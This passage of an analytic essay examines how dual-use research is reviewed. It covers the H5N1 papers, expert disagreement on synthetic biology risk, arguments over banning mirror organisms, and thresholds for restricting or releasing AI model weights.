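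Restricting the results would also have posed a diplomatic problem for the United States. Under an international agreement, countries that share flu viruses are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them, and some might have stopped sending samples in response. Patterson warned that the United States could seem to be withholding vital information from the regions most at risk.

These are good reasons not to redact a paper, but they have nothing to do with how likely misuse is. If redaction was right in principle, a secure way of sharing details should be set up before the next dangerous paper arrives, since nobody can do it in the few weeks before publication. The board asked for one in both of its reviews. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommended criteria for redaction and secure platforms with different levels of access.

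### Eighteen experts and four projects

The H5N1 review involved one board and two similar papers, so it can't show how much a verdict depends on who the reviewers are. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) tested this by asking 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms with new abilities). The projects aimed to protect crops from bacterial disease, widen the range of proteins that scientists can design, control cockroaches, and make the psychedelic drug psilocybin more cheaply for medical research.

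Participants read a few pages about each project, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, and rated the risk from 1 to 5. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project. For two projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did, and the experts were no more confident in their ratings than the students were.

The experts disagreed even more about the field as a whole. Greene and colleagues gave them the official definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) and asked what percentage of current synthetic biology could qualify. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100%. The average was 46%, almost the same as the students' 48%.

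The experts also chose among eight possible precautions, from extra training to stopping the project. Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed, on average, about 60% of the precautions. That sounds respectable, but each expert endorsed only 2.43 of the eight on average, or about 30%. Two people who endorsed precautions at random at that rate would both say yes or both say no in

$$0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$$

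of cases. So the experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce. (The comparison is rough, because it treats all eight precautions as equally popular.)

Two of the eight experts who gave an opinion on stopping the crop project wanted to stop it. If these eight are typical, a random panel of five, the smallest that US policy allows, has a $(6/8)^5$ or 24% chance of including nobody with that view. One in eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project, which makes the chance 51%. Whether a committee hears the case for stopping a project may therefore depend on who happens to be chosen for it.

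The cockroach project is the most puzzling. The competition's organisers consider it a near miss and adopted new rules after it, but the experts gave it the lowest average risk rating of the four, 1.6. The experts may have overlooked something, or the organisers may have overreacted. Nobody knows the correct ratings, so the experiment can show that reviewers disagree but not who is right.

Reviewers may disagree less in practice, for several reasons. The samples were small, and the participants worked alone, whereas real committees discuss a project and can question the scientists. The projects were all borderline cases, with no obviously harmless or highly dangerous ones for comparison. The data are from 2021, before the current American rules, and all the experts were from the United States, Canada or Europe. Still, a committee's judgement matters most in borderline cases, and discussion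 can make a group more certain of a view its members already share.

The main rating also combined likelihood with severity, so a reviewer who expects minor misuse and one who fears an improbable disaster could both choose 3. Some ratings may also have differed because reviewers defined "dual-use" differently. For example, students gave the psilocybin project an average of 3.5 and experts gave it 1.8, and the two groups may have disagreed about whether making illegal drugs counts.

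### Why do reviews find so little?

The experts thought nearly half of synthetic biology might be of concern, but journals and funders flag almost nothing. Most of the figures below are from *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, and the two NIH surveys are from Holtcamp.

| What people screened | Number screened | Number flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts at American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | Extra security review |
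| Biology submissions to Nature's publisher, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | None rejected over misuse |
| Grant applications to the Wellcome Trust, 2009–early 2014 | Not given | 2 | Both refused on scientific merit |
| Summaries of NIH research, 2009 | 3,444 | About 100 | Flagged for dual-use potential at a first screening |
| Research registered with the NIH's biosafety committee, 2004–2008 | 734 | About 12 | On closer review, none readily usable for harm |

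Reviewers may have flagged few projects because few were dangerous. The last row supports this, because reviewers who looked closely at the dozen flagged projects cleared them all. But the US government increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of that money went to the kind of work most likely to cause concern. If reviewers were good at spotting such work, they should have flagged more.

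Alternatively, reviewers may notice dangerous work but set a high threshold for acting on it. Besides the usual presumption in favour of research, Rappert points to the lack of any organised group of security specialists pressing for restrictions. A high threshold could explain why *Nature*'s publisher rejected none of the 28 papers its editors flagged, but not why they flagged only 28 out of 74,000, since flagging a paper doesn't commit anyone to rejecting it.

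Poor detection explains that better. The NIH's search flagged 1.6% of registered projects, about 40 times the rate at *Nature*'s publisher, although registered laboratory projects may be riskier than the average biology paper. Only 7.7% of the 155 journals that replied to a survey had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and one editor had handled such papers without having heard the term.

Reviewers and the public also pay more attention to some risky studies than to others. The Australian mousepox researchers have argued that work before and after their famous paper also indicated how to make viruses more lethal, but few people noticed. Reviewers usually judge one paper at a time, and each may add little to what is already known. The reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus followed a long series of funded and published studies, so officials could have discussed the whole programme years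 earlier.

Most likely, few papers are flagged because reviewers miss dangerous ones, and even fewer are refused because the threshold for refusal is high. These figures can't show how much dangerous research there is, because a dangerous paper that a reviewer misses is recorded the same way as a safe one.

Journals could estimate how many worrying papers they miss. Suppose two teams separately screen the same 10,000 papers. One flags 20, the other flags 30, and six papers are on both lists. The second team has found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If the teams work independently and all the worrying papers are equally easy to spot, the second team has also found about 30% of the total, so its 30 papers suggest a total of about 100. Together the teams flagged 44, so they missed about 56. The teams would need to agree beforehand on what counts as worrying, or a small overlap might only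 reflect different standards.

### The record of published papers

The bird-flu papers followed several other contested decisions to publish. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) lists the best-known cases: the mousepox paper of 2001, a 2002 paper on an artificially made poliovirus, and the 1918 flu papers of 2005. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, editors also published a later study of a different bird flu and one on horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

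There is no public evidence that anyone has used these papers in an attack, but this is only slightly reassuring. By 2026 the mousepox paper had been available for 25 years, the poliovirus paper for 24, the 1918 work for 21 and the two bird-flu papers for 14 each, or 98 years in total. If each paper had a 1% chance each year of leading to an attack, the chance of seeing no attack would be $0.99^{98}$, or 37%. With an annual chance of 0.1%, it would be 91%, and with one in a million, almost 100%.

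We therefore can't tell from the clean record whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. For an attack that would kill 10 million people, that is the difference between 10,000 and 10 expected deaths per paper per year.

The record may also be incomplete. Governments keep weapons programmes secret, a group that tries and fails may go unnoticed, and investigators may be unable to trace an attack to a particular paper. Better equipment could also make an old paper more useful to an attacker.

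Known attacks provide some evidence about motive and ability. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with Salmonella, making 751 people ill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin but failed, and al-Qaeda is believed to have sought biological weapons without success. So some people want to cause this kind of harm, but the groups we know about either used a simple method or couldn't make a sophisticated one work. This gives some support to the view that advanced research is hard to misuse. It also suggests that the main obstacle has been a lack of ability, and a published paper can increase people's ability.

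### What reviewers aren't allowed to know

Few scientists know much about the people who might misuse their work. The mousepox researchers and their editors had no access to classified information about who might possess the smallpox virus, which could have helped them judge what their result meant for smallpox. Universities often leave dual-use questions to biosafety committees, which exist mainly to prevent accidents. Ron Atlas, a biologist who helped write the Fink report, told Holtcamp that these groups probably "don't think about dual use, just biosafety".

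Members of the NSABB have security clearances, but the argument over their briefing suggests that secret information may do little to settle how likely misuse is. Intelligence agencies can watch known groups, but have more trouble detecting a disaffected scientist who has told nobody about a plan. Rappert adds that reviewers need methods for interpreting secret information as well as access to it, and that few people have described such methods.

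Evidence of motive can also be mistaken for evidence of ability. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), Senator Joseph Lieberman cited a warning that al-Qaeda's branch in Arabia had appealed for supporters with degrees in microbiology or chemistry to develop a weapon of mass destruction. The appeal is good evidence that the group wanted such a weapon, but it may also suggest that it lacked the skills to make one.

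Inglesby concluded that nobody can accurately predict how likely a malicious scientist, group or state is to repeat an experiment, and that people who think they know every attacker's abilities are fooling themselves. He therefore based his case against publication, as Osterholm and Relman did, on grave consequences and doubtful benefits. If anyone used that reasoning as a general rule, the chance of misuse would no longer limit what they could restrict, so they would need an independent check on the benefits.

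### Better estimates

A standard form isn't enough to improve reviewers' judgements. In the iGEM experiment, students rated each project before and after working through the official questions, and their average ratings hardly changed. Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers more information, such as how often similar projects succeed, roughly how many people have the necessary skills, and how large the main terrorist groups are. They also suggest that committee members write down their views privately and share them before any discussion, so that confident or senior people don't sway the rest.

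They also want reviewers to explain what harm they expect and how it would happen. It would help to go further and ask for a separate estimate of each link in the chain. Here are two invented reviewers of the same paper:

| Link | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | A's estimate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is dangerous | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Someone wants to misuse it | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| The paper gives that person the missing ability | 2% | 1% | 2 |
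| Defences fail | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| All four | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200,000 | 400 |

On a five-point scale, these reviewers might choose 4 and 2 and then argue about whether the virus is dangerous, even though they nearly agree on that. The table shows that most of their disagreement is about motive. If an intelligence analyst could settle the question of motive, the reviewers' estimates would differ by a factor of only eight. If nobody could settle it, the committee would at least know that its verdict depended on a guess about motive.

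Separate estimates would also let people find out which reviewers forecast well. Misuse is too rare for forecasts of it to be scored, but forecasts of some other links can be. Reviewers could predict whether an experiment will produce a dangerous result, or whether another laboratory will reproduce it within two years. A common scoring method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If another laboratory reproduces the result, a reviewer who gave that an 80% chance scores 0.04 and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

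Predictions about benefits can be tested in the same way. In 2012 the two sides of the NSABB could have predicted whether any country's flu surveillance would be using the new data within five years, and later boards would have known whose judgement to trust. A good record on such questions would be a reason to trust a reviewer's predictions about what an experiment will produce, who could repeat it and who will benefit. It would be much weaker evidence that the reviewer can predict whether anyone will want to use the result to kill people.

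## Can research be stopped for a danger nobody can yet create?

When the NSABB reviewed the bird-flu papers, its members could consider how ill the viruses had made the ferrets. There is no comparable evidence for mirror organisms, because none exists, and most specialists think it will take at least ten years to make one. Many scientists still want governments to forbid attempts to create them, and in July 2026 the United States ruled out federal funding for such attempts.

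Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, with few exceptions, and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror organism, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Evolution works in small steps and couldn't reverse them all at once, so the first mirror organism would have to come from a laboratory. Chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades, and a few occur in nature.

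### From enthusiasm to alarm

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite, and the group hoped they would lead to new drugs and clues to the origin of life. No immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The agency awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total (Congressional Research Service 2025).

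Chemists at Purdue University warned in 1992 that ordinary life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism, but the idea then seemed too remote to worry about. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, returned to it with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation studying catastrophic biological risks. In 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, the former NSABB member who had wanted one of the bird-flu papers censored. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to look for a mistake in the reasoning, and none of them could find one. Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 grant money, then joined a group that tried to prove the fear wrong but became convinced it was justified.

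*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) appeared in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, but the group concluded that nobody should unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.

### Four premises

Their argument needs four things to be true, and the support for them varies a good deal.

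| Premise | How the authors put it | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| People could make a mirror bacterium | "Likely at least a decade away" | Inference from progress on the parts |
| It could evade immune defences | It "would likely evade many" of them | Experiments on mirror proteins, then inference to whole cells |
| It could persist and spread | It "could rapidly proliferate" | Inference from chemistry, and an analogy with invasive species |
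| Nobody could recall it | Countermeasures are "very unlikely to be sufficient" | Inference from the size of the task |

The claim that people could make a mirror cell rests on two lines of research. Chemists are making larger mirror molecules, and other scientists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. If both succeed, somebody could combine the results, but both have a long way to go. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror molecules, reports that one fragment of a mirror protein took nearly four years to make. The team has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and is still years from finishing. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living cells. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of ten to 30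 years. The geneticist George Church, who signed the *Science* paper, is more worried. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he says someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

The claim about immunity has the most direct experimental support. The immune system cuts up foreign proteins to recognise them, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up and don't reliably trigger antibodies. James Smith, who leads a fund set up to discuss these risks, draws an analogy with people born without just one important immune pathway, who often die young.

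Evidence about mirror proteins may not apply to whole bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that some ordinary bacteria have right-handed amino acids in their outer coats, and that animals make antibodies against them. Other critics note that the sugars on cell surfaces are less uniform in their handedness than proteins are, so the immune system may recognise the mirror versions. Some chemical defences don't depend on handedness, though Kamat (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, suggests they might work more slowly. The immunologist Timothy Hand at first dismissed the fear because mammals can make antibodies against any shape, but he changed his mind when he considered that the body has to detect an invader before it makes them. All this is decent evidence that immune defences would be weaker, but much poorer evidence that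 they would fail. The difference matters a lot, because a germ that most people clear slowly is a medical problem rather than a global catastrophe.

The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria almost certainly wouldn't stop a mirror bacterium from persisting, because they have to fit their targets and wouldn't fit it. Food is a harder problem, since many nutrients have a handedness too. Adamala and colleagues reply that some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have none, so mirror versions of those bacteria could do the same. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the organism would still be "at a gross competitive disadvantage". Adamala and colleagues accept that it would have disadvantages but think the lack of predators might outweigh them, though nobody has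 measured either effect.

The comparison with invasive species is weaker than it looks, because every invasive species had already succeeded somewhere else. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) similarly said that what we know about survival comes from organisms that survived, even though the fossil record is full of species that died out.

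The case that nobody could recall the organism is stronger. Laboratories have accidents. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and somebody else could deliberately omit it. Antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could protect every soil and ocean.

The authors say only that they "cannot rule out" the worst outcome, lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. But they also give a mechanism for each step, and some laboratory evidence for one, so the danger is at least plausible in the sense defined earlier, rather than merely possible. A careless laboratory would be enough to cause it, even without an attacker.

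### Is a ban premature?

Zhu is the most prominent critic of early restrictions. He compares them to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, and argues that if a danger this distant justified a moratorium, so would many other dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science. He also worries that restrictions would hold back useful chemistry. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke milder immune reactions, and dozens are already in development as drugs. Others might serve as calorie-free sweeteners or break down plastic.

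Adamala and colleagues had asked for no new restrictions on this chemistry and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. They would forbid work that aims to create mirror bacteria, and would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Much of Zhu's objection is therefore to a ban they didn't propose. The worry still has some basis, because funders may not distinguish this chemistry from work on mirror bacteria. Britain's main public research funder has added mirror biology as a whole to its guidance on research with potential for misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

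Zhu's point that the organism is far beyond present science is correct, but it does surprisingly little against a ban on building one. Let c be the chance that anyone would succeed if allowed to try, p the chance that a finished organism would cause a catastrophe, H the deaths in that catastrophe and B the lives the organism would otherwise save. A ban is better when

$$c \times p \times H > c \times B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{H}.$$

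The chance of success cancels out. If nobody can make a mirror bacterium, a ban prevents no harm but also sacrifices none of the organism's benefits. (It may still cost something in paperwork and nervous chemists.)

B is probably small. Mirror bacteria might be convenient factories for mirror drugs, but chemists can make these drugs in other ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that the organism would save 25,000 lives that nothing else could, and that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The break-even probability is then 1 in 40,000. Now suppose a finished organism has a 10% chance of getting out, by accident or on purpose, then a 30% chance of overcoming immune defences, a 20% chance of spreading worldwide and a 50% chance of defeating every countermeasure. The product is 0.3%, or 120 times the break-even value. The ban would still be justified if all four estimates were three times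 too high, which gives about 1 in 27,000, but not if all four were ten times too high. Someone as sceptical as Ellington, who ranks mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to the human race, could reasonably think they are that far off.

### Where to draw the line

The calculation changes for the steps that come before an organism, because some of these would be useful in themselves. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror drugs without anyone building a cell. Suppose it would save 100,000 lives, but would also raise the chance that somebody eventually builds a mirror bacterium by one percentage point. On the figures above, that adds

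$$0.01 \times 0.003 \times 10^9 = 30{,}000$$

expected deaths, and the work should go ahead. If it raised the chance by ten points, the expected deaths would be 300,000 and it should not. Everything depends on how much easier the ribosome would make the remaining steps. Adamala thinks the path from there would be fairly straightforward, while Zhu sees a fundamental gap between such a machine and a living cell. Participants in the National Academies workshop listed this among the open questions. Here Zhu's doubts about feasibility do count.

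In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues support the ban on mirror bacteria but argue that the *Science* paper, which Devaraj and Isaacs had signed, drew too few lines for earlier research. That paper drew lines at the genome and the full set of proteins. Devaraj and colleagues propose five possible barriers where scientists and the public would stop and reconsider, from making an ordinary ribosome from scratch to ensuring that a finished mirror bacterium can't reproduce outside a laboratory. They suggest that making a mirror ribosome could be forbidden for now, since nobody could cross that line without noticing and the next one is much closer to a living cell. Their model is the line between editing genes in a patient's body and editing genes that children will inherit, which has lasted for 50 years.

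Zhu would put the first checkpoint at the assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell, and expects that governments would still have time to act after that. This is a sensible point to reconsider the rules on ribosomes, because waiting until then allows research that may save lives to continue. But the checkpoint is a poor reason to delay banning the organism itself, since almost nobody would be worse off without it in the meantime.

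### Meetings, moratoria and a footnote

The warning led to an unusual number of meetings. In February 2025, participants at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting urged that nobody create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it wouldn't pose severe risks. Scientists met in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, which it cannot enforce. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

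The discussions didn't settle how dangerous mirror organisms would be. At the National Academies workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September, one speaker concluded that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and others asked whether the organisms could survive in nature. Some scientists still see a case for making them. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, speakers at a Japanese symposium presented estimates of the economic benefits alongside the risks.

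By June 2026, Imperiale and Casadevall had applied their test for gain-of-function research to mirror life. The criteria are whether an experiment addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed it up, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. The pair concluded that work on most mirror molecules passes but creating mirror organisms fails, partly because there may be safer ways to make the same proteins.

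The US funding policy followed on 20 July. Its list of dangerous outcomes starts with making a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote adds that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". Mirror organisms fit that description awkwardly, since there is no existing agent to make worse. But the policy bans funding for work that "seeks" such an outcome, however unlikely it is to succeed, so the ban can apply even though nobody can yet create a mirror organism.

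The footnote is much less useful for earlier steps. A mirror ribosome isn't an organism, and whether a project to build one needs independent review depends on what the policy means by "could potentially result", which is unclear. The footnote also omits Adamala and colleagues' condition that compelling evidence of safety could change their recommendation.

### What justifies the restriction?

Esvelt bases the case on severity. He told Ornes that the risk of losing humanity's entire future is "not worth any small fraction of the economy". Imperiale and Casadevall come close to this view, writing that if an escape would be an existential threat, "even the remotest possibility" of one must be taken seriously. The same reasoning also applies to Munthe's black hole, which is why Zhu's objection about all the other distant dangers has force. When Imperiale presented his test at the National Academies,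 Gerald Epstein replied that it was insufficient if the risk was "credibly ending multicellular life on Earth", and Imperiale agreed. The word "credibly" is essential, because anyone can describe a catastrophe that ends all life.

The warning about mirror bacteria differs from most of these because it describes how the harm would occur. Critics can therefore dispute specific claims, as they did with the evidence on sugars and antibodies, and reviewers have some idea of which experiments would change the estimate.

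Such incomplete evidence is sufficient mainly because little is lost by abstaining. If mirror bacteria could save 2.5 million lives that nothing else could, the break-even probability in the invented example would rise from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 400. The estimated danger of 0.3% would barely exceed it, and reasonable people could support going ahead. The scientists themselves also lose little by abstaining. A commentary published by Think Global Health reports that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, as far as its authors know.

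A ban on mirror organisms may become harder to pass. Glass, the synthetic biologist who attended the 2019 meeting and later signed the warning, imagines a drug company that promises to keep its mirror organisms safely contained. Once a company has invested in them, a ban will have opponents with money to lose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares the situation with that of nuclear weapons, which governments began trying to control in 1946, after the United States had used them and when many countries were reluctant to give up the option. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises starting now on the measures that take longest, such as laws and treaties.

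The argument for acting early is stronger because governments can lift a ban but couldn't remove a mirror bacterium that had spread around the world. That argument still requires evidence that the bacterium would spread.

Agreement among scientists is evidence about the danger, and it is stronger evidence when they give up their own projects. Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Yet people agree more about the ban than about the risk. Zhu doubts much of the case for early restrictions but has joined a voluntary effort to prevent the creation of anything, of either handedness, that could endanger health or the environment. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of Esvelt's early work and helps to fund the group that requested the National Academies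 workshop. These funding ties are a reason to want more tests by people who had no part in the warning, though they don't make the warning wrong.

### Asilomar, and how a ban could end

Supporters of early restraint often cite the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where geneticists discussed recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genetic material from one organism into another. The geneticists feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Scientists paused some of the work until there were safety rules, and in June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. It relaxed them over the next few years as experience accumulated and the feared harms didn't appear.

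The meeting was less orderly than its reputation suggests. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that participants didn't start establishing guidelines until lawyers brought up liability. The rules were still reasonable given what people knew at the time, even if the fear later faded. Strict rules also don't have to drive an industry away. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes how the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated the same research, and how the biotechnology company Biogen then chose the city for a pilot plant.

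The comparison is limited because research done under the Asilomar restrictions produced the evidence for relaxing them. Researchers could start with the safest experiments, in secure laboratories, and learn from the results. A ban on mirror organisms allows no such first experiment. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* quotes the record of an expert meeting that British officials held in January 2025, which says that many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life comes into being. If so, a ban that lasts until research proves the organisms safe may be permanent.

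Alta Charo, a legal scholar, raised this problem at the National Academies workshop. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on human gene editing had advised waiting for a "societal consensus" without defining one, and Charo considers a moratorium with no criteria for lifting it a veiled call for prohibition. An automatic end date suits most restrictions on speculative harms, but it would be risky here because political neglect could let a ban lapse just as the technology became practical. It would be better to set a date for reviewing the ban and list the findings that would count for or against keeping it.

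Scientists could obtain some of those findings without building anything dangerous. Adamala and colleagues themselves recommend studying how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, and workshop participants suggested testing components that both sides had agreed on. A strong immune response would weaken the case for the ban, though it wouldn't show how a whole organism would fare in soil or seawater. Zhu, and Imperiale and Casadevall, also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already live somewhere on Earth, unnoticed because biologists can't grow most microbes in the laboratory. They have no evidence for this. Finding such a microbe would suggest that existing life can cope with at least one kind of mirror organism, but failing to find one would prove very little.

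## What threshold should apply to AI models and AI research?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening for several coherent paragraphs. It published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible misuses, including writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, and automating abuse, spam and phishing. These fears were plausible, but OpenAI gave little evidence that propagandists or criminals needed the help. GPT-2 was also not very reliable, since only about half its samples were reasonable even on popular topics. The company called its decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and knew that others could reproduce the model.

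OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November while outside partners studied them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several people fully or partly replicated the work during this time. In August OpenAI said a partner's findings, or misuse of the latest version, might change its plans. One partner then showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

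One reason OpenAI gave was a survey in which people rated the credibility of text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the August version scored 6.72. OpenAI was right to ask what the full model would add, but it was comparing the model with one it had released itself three months earlier. The full model's gain over the May version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large.

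Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The delay still seems defensible, because it lasted nine months and specialists had questions they could answer in that time. The full model wasn't available for most of that period, so the lack of misuse doesn't prove that the fear was unfounded.

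### Released weights and hosted models

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, modify it and pass it on. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a developer who releases weights can stop further downloads but can't revoke existing copies, and usually can't see how people use them. A journal that has published a dangerous paper is in much the same position. If users instead have to send their requests to the developer's servers, the developer can block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model.

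A model's weights can be more dangerous than a paper because the model does some of the work for its user. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) similarly consider a theoretical robotics paper less "misuse ready" than a mature software package. Restricting an AI paper should therefore require more evidence than restricting a finished model, unless the paper provides the only thing a capable attacker lacks.

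Releasing a model's weights can cause much more expected harm than hosting the model. Suppose a model might have a dangerous ability that would cause 100 expected deaths a year while people could use it. If a company hosts the model and withdraws it after three months, the ability would cause 25 expected deaths. If the company releases the weights and defences take five years to catch up, it would cause 500. If the benefits are the same either way, the minimum chance of a dangerous ability that would justify holding the model back is 20 times lower for releasing the weights than for hosting.

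Open models have different benefits from hosted ones, though. Outside researchers can examine open models closely, hospitals can use them without sending patients' data to anyone, and people who defend computer networks can adapt them. Hosting protects the public only if the company's filters work and nobody steals the weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that thresholds should be lower for open models. It would judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it, since the model's safeguards may not survive modification. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. Its example of good practice is the release of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then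 got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is close to what OpenAI did with GPT-2, and both releases were staged because a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

### Three standards of evidence

Developers and their critics disagree about what evidence should be enough to justify restricting a model. Most positions are versions of three standards, which differ most when evidence is missing.

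| Standard | What justifies a restriction | If nobody has good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated marginal risk | Evidence that the model adds to what people could already do | The developer may release the model |
| Capability threshold | Tests in which the model shows a specified dangerous ability | The developer may release the model, unless the rules treat a failure to test as a failed test |
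| Inability to rule the ability out | The developer can't show that the model is safely below the threshold | The restriction applies |

Kapoor and colleagues defend the first standard for open models. They ask anyone who warns of misuse to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk open models add, consider how defences could adapt, and state the remaining assumptions. They applied these steps to seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models increased the risk, though their conclusions could still be correct.

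The standard doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The models made this much easier than photo editing had, and there were already victims. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the added risk to be low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They said this would hold only if the balance between attack and defence didn't change dramatically as models improved. A finding of low marginal risk therefore applies to the models of a particular time and can quickly become outdated.

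The choice of baseline causes more trouble. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's 2025 study of its own open model, gave extra weight to how much the model added to existing ones, including other companies' open models. The 2025 study was right to ask this, but if every developer does the same, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and each new model raises that chance by a tenth. After 20 releases it is

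$$1\% \times 1.1^{20} \approx 6.7\%,$$

although no single release did much.

A fixed baseline avoids this. In one of its thresholds for biological weapons, the AI company Anthropic compares what a team could do with its model to what the team could do if the best models available were those of 2023. But a fixed baseline can exaggerate what a developer would achieve by holding back one model when rivals offer the same abilities. It is best to use both comparisons. A government can use the fixed baseline to judge how much danger has built up, while a developer deciding whether to release a model can compare it with those already available to see how much difference its decision will make.

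*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones. It also cites research finding that open models are only six to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, keeping a dangerous ability in closed models mostly gives everyone else some months to prepare before open models have it too.

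### What the developers' frameworks require

Most large AI companies have published frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in the model's September 2026 system card.

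Thresholds for hacking vary more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' policies. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold requires enough help with serious attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. An earlier version of its policy listed the danger but left the threshold undecided. The February 2026 version dropped the category, though the company still tests for it.

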